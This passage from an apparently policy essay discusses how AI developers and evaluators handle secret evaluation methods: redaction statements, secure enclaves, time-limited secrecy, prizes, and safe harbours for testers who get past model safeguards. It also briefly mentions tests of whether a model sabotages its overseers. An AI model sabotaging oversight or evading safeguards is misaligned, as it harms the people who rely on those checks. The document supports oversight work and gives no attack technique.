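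Six of the seven groups faced a low, medium or high share of poor systems and saw either no information or only the accuracy scores, with one group for each combination. The seventh group faced a high share and saw both scores.

Without information, people used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were poor. They learned only slightly from experience. Accuracy scores didn't make them delegate more often but did help them pick better systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it shrank when poor systems dominated the market.

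People given full information avoided the poor systems, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They lost around 20% on average compared with delegating everything. People who saw only accuracy scores but faced few poor systems did about as well as people who had full information but faced many. Erlei and colleagues conclude that disclosure should be easy to act on, and that completeness matters less.

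This is encouraging for short public summaries. But the experimenters chose what to disclose, and the accuracy scores were true and comparable across systems, whereas real developers choose their own tests. If a weak method produced some of the scores and a strong one produced the others, readers could easily prefer the more dangerous model. The experiment supports requiring everyone to disclose the same few things, but it provides much less evidence about voluntary disclosure. Its participants were also choosing a tool, which is easier than judging the chance of a catastrophe.

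### Saying what a redaction changes

Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing parts matter, but an evaluator who has read everything can tell them. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator draft a detailed report at least every three months and show it to the developer, which may remove sensitive information under a narrow, agreed definition. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The published report would then state whether any redactions are material to its conclusions.

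They also want developers to give the evaluator a reason whenever they refuse a request for information. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require justifications for redactions and let the government set standards for them.

METR's statements about its 2026 contracts and redactions show that evaluators can do this, and its November assessment of Anthropic shows that the answer isn't always reassuring. But "material" is vague. An evaluator could instead publish two estimates, one based on the public evidence alone and one based on all the evidence. If the first put the chance of some disaster at 3% and the second put it at 8%, readers would learn the direction and size of the difference without seeing any secrets.

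Stating how much the redacted evidence changed the risk estimate could sometimes reveal confidential information. If a report contained only one confidential measurement, a competitor might work out its value by comparing the estimates made with and without it. The evaluator could then give a range for the change, or say only that the redacted evidence raised the estimated risk.

Such statements could also encourage too much redaction. A developer might remove more if it knew that the evaluator would reassure readers, and an evaluator that needed access next year might be too quick to reassure them. Another evaluator or an official should therefore check a few of the statements against the full reports. The statements also can't reveal a method that the evaluator never knew about.

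### Keeping both sides' secrets during a test

A developer wants to protect its model from the evaluator, and the evaluator wants to protect its test from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and $R_E$ what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let $P_E$ and $R_M$ be the same things the other way round. The problem exists when

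$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

The developer may want to hide the model's weights, training data and details of its safeguards, but the evaluator may need some of these, or a version of the model without safeguards. The evaluator also has questions and scoring methods to protect. Bucknall and colleagues find that existing arrangements mostly protect the developer. Their example is OpenAI's o3, whose scores on the ARC-AGI reasoning test came only from a "semi-private" set of questions. The test's organisers did not use their most secret questions, because OpenAI's servers would have received them.

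Bucknall and colleagues look to cryptography and special hardware for solutions. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. A test could go like this:

1. The two sides agree on what information may leave the enclave, for example a score from 0 to 48.
2. The hardware proves to both of them that it is running the agreed software.
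3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test.
4. The test runs, the score comes out, and the enclave erases everything else.

The enclave hides the prompts from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. A score from 0 to 48 carries less than 6 bits of information, so an evaluator could hardly use it to extract the model's weights. The enclave could also record a fingerprint of the weights, so the evaluator could later check that the developer had released the version it tested.

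Such a mechanism could reduce adverse selection by letting a contractor or rival developer use its best method without revealing it. It would also ease Arrow's problem, because a contractor could prove before being paid that its method raised a score from 20 to 30.

But a score alone shows the developer that something is wrong without showing what to fix. The developer would also learn nothing about the technique, so it couldn't improve its own tests. Skilled testers read transcripts and change their approach as they go, so they need much more output than a score, and each transcript reveals more about the model. Researchers have broken several secure enclave designs, and a developer might not trust one with weights worth billions of dollars. The approach seems best suited to fixed tests with automatic scoring and least suited to open-ended red-teaming. It could also make secrecy permanent,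 since a holder that can earn money from a hidden method has even less reason to publish it.

### Secrecy with an end date

Most commercial reasons for secrecy weaken with time, so a rule could let a developer keep a method private for a limited period. When the developer first used the method in a release decision, it would deposit a dated description with a trusted third party and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it. After, say, nine months, it would publish the description, and anyone could check it against the fingerprint. The developer could ask for an extension if publishing the method would still be dangerous, but not for commercial reasons.

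In the earlier threshold example, holders got a reward of 30 for publishing but lost 60% of the method's value, so they published only methods worth less than 50. Suppose a method loses half its value every six months because models change and rivals catch up. A method worth 80 then falls below 50 after about four months, and one worth 100 after six. Holders would eventually publish everything without a deadline, as long as they remembered to. The deadline would matter mainly for methods that lose value slowly and for holders who never get round to publishing.

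The public also needs the methods to still be useful when they are released. A prompting trick that works on only one generation of models may be worthless by then.

Time limits on secrecy are common in other fields. Google's security researchers normally give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on some papers suggests that AI companies also find delay useful. Nobody seems to have tried a deadline for evaluation methods, and developers could evade one fairly easily by no longer writing methods down, or by changing a method slightly before each deadline and claiming that it was new.

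### Buying methods

If a holder keeps a method private because publishing it would cost too much, a buyer could pay the difference. In the same threshold example, offering an extra 30 for every published method would persuade even the holder of a method worth 100. But the buyer would also pay 30 for each of the weak methods, which their holders would have published anyway.

The buyer could instead pay 0.3 times a method's value. Holders would then publish everything, and the average payment would be only 15. If the buyer offered a smaller flat prize of 20, holders would publish methods worth up to about 83 and keep the most valuable ones private.

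To pay for a method according to its value, the buyer has to measure that value without getting the method for free. France did something like this in 1839, when it bought Louis Daguerre's photographic process. Daguerre showed the secret to François Arago, a respected scientist and politician, who vouched for it. Parliament then granted pensions to Daguerre and to the son of his late partner, and the government made the process public. A government institute could similarly assess a private evaluation method by running it on a test model and comparing it with the best public methods.

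METR's 2023 rewards for difficult test tasks show that an evaluator can buy test material on a modest budget. A developer's best elicitation technique could cost far more. If a technique saved a company a tenth of the cost of a $1 billion training run, the company might reasonably want $100 million for it. Prizes are therefore more promising for work by academics and small contractors, and for methods with little use in products, such as tests of whether a model sabotages its overseers.

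A buyer could also do harm by publishing techniques that make models more capable, since this helps every developer build more powerful products. Ding's results on subsidies show how paying for publication can speed up a race. Sellers would also be tempted to offer methods that are about to become obsolete. If the buyer kept its purchases secret, the public would gain nothing directly, but secrecy might still be the best arrangement for dangerous methods.

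### Protecting outside testers

Some people who find good methods have no contract with any developer. A student who finds a way past a model's safeguards may keep quiet for fear of losing an account or facing a lawsuit. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but companies can still sue or close accounts. It is also unclear how well this computer security policy covers someone who coaxes a model into giving dangerous advice.

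A safe harbour would be a legal or contractual promise that developers won't punish testers who follow certain rules. These rules might require testers to avoid other people's data, stop once the problem is clear, and report it privately. A shared reporting office could then pass the report to every developer whose models might have the same weakness, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. The tester could publish the method after the developers had fixed the problem or a deadline had passed.

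Bug hunters report many software flaws when companies protect and pay them, which suggests that the same approach can work for AI. But AI models are harder to fix. A programmer can often correct a software bug in a few lines, while blocking one version of a prompt may leave many others that still work. A fixed deadline for publication could therefore make dangerous methods public before developers had fixed them. Attackers might also claim to be researchers, and developers would have to read a lot of poor reports, many of them written by AI.

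Employees know about methods and results that outsiders never see, so protecting whistleblowers could reveal more than a safe harbour would. SB 53 contains some whistleblower protections. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, lists them among its contents, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act a month later mentions none. An employee could report that a company hid an alarming result without revealing the technique behind it. Publishing the technique might just give away a trade secret, so the law would have to distinguish between these two kinds of disclosure.

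Outside testers also need somebody to act on what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as measurement standards, a way to tell affected people about failed tests, and a duty to fix the problems.

### Which secrets each mechanism reaches

| Mechanism | Method | Test items | Results | Evidence | Access to the model |
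|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting laws | Mostly for officials and auditors | Little effect | Public summaries | Auditors see more than the public | Verifiers, under the FRONTIER Act |
| Confidential sharing | Members and officials | Members and officials | Members and officials | Where the developer agrees | Where the developer agrees |
| Redaction statements | Only if the evaluator saw it | Little effect | Show whether missing results matter | Show whether missing evidence matters | Can record refusals |
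| Secure enclaves | Holder can use it without revealing it | Same | Agreed outputs only | Little | Deeper access with less risk of theft |
| Secrecy with an end date | Public, after a delay | Public, once retired | Public, after a delay | Public, after a delay | No effect |
| Prizes and purchase | Public, if the price is high enough | Buyer can commission new ones | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |
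| Safe harbours | Outsiders' own methods | Outsiders' own items | Outsiders' own findings | Outsiders' own transcripts | Protects use of released models |
| Whistleblower protection | Limited by trade secrets | Little effect | Hidden results | Internal documents, within limits | No effect |
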